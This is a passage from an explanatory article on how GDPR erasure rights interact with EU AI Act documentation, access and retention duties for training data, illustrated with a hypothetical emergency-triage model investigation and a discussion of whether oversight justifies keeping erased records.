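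Article 17 applies to the model itself only if the model contains personal data. The main guidance on this is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. National authorities decide this case by case, relying partly on the developer's documentation.

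If a model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, so an erasure request presumably covers only the stored records. Otherwise, the request may extend to the model itself, and *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* notes that deleting data from a model can be technically complex.

Differential privacy should make the test easier to pass, because the EDPB accepts evidence that a model resists attacks. But a memorization test like the one Google ran on VaultGemma requires the original records, so a developer would have to run it before erasing them and keep the result.

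Authorities can go further if the training itself was unlawful. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal* (2024), a law firm's summary of the opinion, lists remedies from a fine to erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both. The remedy must be proportionate, and one consideration is whether the model can be retrained. Erasing both the dataset and the model would leave a later auditor with almost nothing to examine.

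### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act with effect from July 27, 2026. A marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows changes to Articles 10 and 11 but not to Articles 18, 53 or 74. The table sets out the current duties in both laws.

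| Provision | Duty | Does it require keeping training records? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 5 | Keep identifiable data no longer than its purpose requires | No |
| GDPR, Article 17 | Erase data on request, with exceptions | No |
| AI Act, Article 4a | Delete sensitive data used to correct bias once the work is done | No, it requires deletion |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Manage training data and examine it for bias | No |
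| AI Act, Articles 11 and 18 | Document the system and keep the documents for ten years | No |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Publish a summary of a general-purpose model's training content | No |
| AI Act, Article 74 | Give authorities access to a high-risk system's training data | Not expressly |
| AI Act, Article 75a | Retain data if the EU's AI Office orders it | Yes, once ordered |

Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as emergency triage, and AI that serves a safety function in regulated products such as medical devices.

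Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to consider where their data came from, how they labeled and cleaned it, and what biases or gaps it has. The data must be representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The article doesn't require developers to keep the data afterwards.

Article 4a covers sensitive data, such as ethnicity, that a company uses to find and correct bias. The rule used to be part of Article 10 and applied only to developers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extended it to other developers and to organizations that use AI systems. All of them must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. They keep a record of why they needed the data, but an auditor can't use that record to repeat the bias test.

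Article 11 requires technical documentation that describes the training data, including its origin and how the developer selected, labeled and cleaned it. The European Union's *Article 18 Documentation keeping* (2024) requires the developer to keep this documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The same applies to documents about quality management, approved changes and decisions by outside assessors, and to the developer's declaration that the system complies. Article 18 doesn't list the training data, the model's parameters or its checkpoints.

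A description of the data can still help to explain a failure. If it shows that one hospital supplied all the labels for a certain illness, an investigator knows where to look first. But nobody can calculate an influence score from a description. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Omnibus requires the European Commission to create. The design of that form will determine how much they have to write about their data.

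Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes early disclosures under this rule and a similar California law as broad and vague. OpenAI's California disclosure lists public internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and human-labeled and user data, but copyright holders can't tell from it whether the data includes their work. Orr argues that even a full inventory wouldn't explain why a developer chose the data. An outside auditor could at least use one to learn which records to ask about.

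Article 74 goes much further for high-risk systems. Where their work requires it, authorities get full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, including remotely. They can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. The article doesn't specify how long the data must remain available.

The Omnibus added Article 75a, which could fill this gap for some systems. It lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess its compliance. Such an order should count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, and so as grounds for refusing erasure, but it can't recover data that has already been deleted. The AI Office also supervises only certain systems, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that are part of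 very large online platforms or search engines. The Omnibus presents the power as an addition to the powers of ordinary market surveillance authorities, which suggests that national authorities don't have it under the Act.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

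### A triage model, an erasure and an investigation

Suppose a company trains a model to rank emergency patients by urgency, using 200,000 records from several hospitals. Software like this is normally both a medical device and a listed high-risk use. The company puts it on the market in September 2028, after both start dates. In 2029, one patient withdraws her consent, the only legal basis for training on her record, and has the record erased. A year later, the national authority responsible for medical devices investigates reports that the model underrates heart attacks in women without chest pain.

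The company must erase its training copy of the patient's record and tell anyone it shared the copy with. The hospital can usually keep the original, because national laws require hospitals to keep medical records for years. Withdrawing consent doesn't make the earlier training unlawful, so the company has to change the model only if the model itself contains her personal data.

The company must keep its technical documentation, which should describe the dataset without reproducing her record. It is less clear whether it may keep a hash of the record or the gradients computed from it, because either could still count as her personal data. If she had already sued over her treatment, the company could keep the record to defend itself, but a general worry that somebody might sue is a much weaker reason to keep it.

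Article 18 of the GDPR provides an alternative to erasure. A person who needs her data for a legal claim can have it stored but otherwise largely unused. That would suit a patient who wants her record out of future training but suspects that the model harmed her.

The authority can demand the documentation, the other 199,999 records, and the validation and testing data. It can probably also obtain the model and any surviving checkpoints under its general product-safety powers, although Article 74 mentions neither. The system's activity logs may be gone, because in most cases the Act requires companies to keep them for only six months.

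If the company left the model unchanged, most attribution methods would still work.

| Method | Could the authority use it? |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | Yes, for the remaining records |
| TracIn | Yes, for the remaining records, if the company kept checkpoints |
| Retraining without a group of records | Yes, but the comparison model would also lack the erased record |
| Scoring the erased record | Only with the hospital's original or stored gradients |

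To score the hospital's original, the authority would need a legal basis for using it, proof that it was in the training data, and the code that prepared it for training. If the company had used approximate unlearning, influence scores for the adjusted model could be misleading. If the company had retrained the model, the authority would need the old version to investigate errors made before the retraining, but Article 18 of the AI Act doesn't require the company to keep that version.

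Erasing one record would rarely hide a pattern of errors, but many erasures by the people affected could. Suppose 2,000 of the records describe women who had heart attacks without chest pain, and hospital staff had wrongly marked 600 of them, or 30 percent, as low urgency. If 300 of those 600 women obtained erasure, the authority would find 300 wrong labels among 1,700 records, or about 18 percent, even though the model had learned from the original 30 percent. Women who were badly treated might well be more likely than others to ask for erasure.

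Statistics could preserve this evidence without the records. If the company had counted the labels for each group of patients before erasing any records, the figure of 600 out of 2,000 could stay in the technical documentation for ten years. A count that large shouldn't identify anyone. But the company would have had to choose the right groups in advance, and few developers would think to count women without chest pain separately.

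The investigation would be harder if the errors affected an ethnic group. If the company had collected data on ethnicity to correct an earlier bias, Article 4a would have required it to delete that data afterwards. The authority would then have to collect the data again from the hospitals or the patients, and would need a legal basis to do so.

### Does the duty to give access justify keeping the data?

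The main legal uncertainty is whether Article 74 of the AI Act counts as a law that requires a developer to keep training data. If it does, the company in the example could have refused the patient's request.

The wording of the AI Act mostly suggests that developers can't refuse an erasure request just because investigators might later need the data. Training data isn't on the Act's list of documents that must be kept for ten years. Under Article 2, the Act doesn't affect the GDPR, apart from two specific exceptions. The Act also requires developers to delete sensitive data used to correct bias. If the chance of a future investigation were enough to refuse erasure, developers could refuse almost every request, because any record might turn out to matter.

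There are also practical reasons to keep little data. Stolen medical records can harm patients whether the company kept them for training or for oversight. People also have reason to doubt promises to restrict how data is used, since Lin and colleagues report that Everalbum and Clearview AI kept personal data after people had explicitly asked for it to be deleted. Regulators want developers to limit data from the start. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, recommends filtering out unnecessary personal data and, where feasible, replacing it with synthetic data. It also recommends an inventory of the data, which would help an auditor.

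On the other hand, a right of access means little if a developer can delete the dataset before the authority can inspect it. A company that knew its data was bad could delete it after launch and call this good privacy practice. Patients harmed by the model also have rights, and without the training data they may never learn why it failed. Those who want to keep restricted copies can point out that European law already uses similar safeguards. Article 4a requires pseudonymization, strict access controls and confidentiality, and the AI Office may use what it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act. A sealed copy that only an authority could open, or a supervised room like the one in the OpenAI litigation, would work similarly.

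This argument is strongest when nobody has asked for erasure. The AI Act requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after they go on the market, which gives them a good reason to keep most of the training data while a system is in use. The GDPR's storage limit should allow that if the developer states the purpose and sets a retention period. Overriding a particular patient's erasure request is harder to justify, especially when her record alone would add almost nothing to an investigation. Neither law addresses the difficult case in which many people from one group request erasure.

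In January 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, said that the EDPB and the European Commission would issue joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR later that year. *A view from Brussels* (2026), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in June that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. The GDPR may also change. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of conference slides, describes a proposed exemption that would let developers process "residual" sensitive data in AI systems under certain conditions. The exemption would give them a legal basis for having such data, which is different from a right to refuse erasure.

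Guidelines can interpret Article 74, but they can't add training data to the ten-year list in Article 18. That would take another amendment to the AI Act, which would also have to specify who could access the data and what happens when someone in it asks for erasure.
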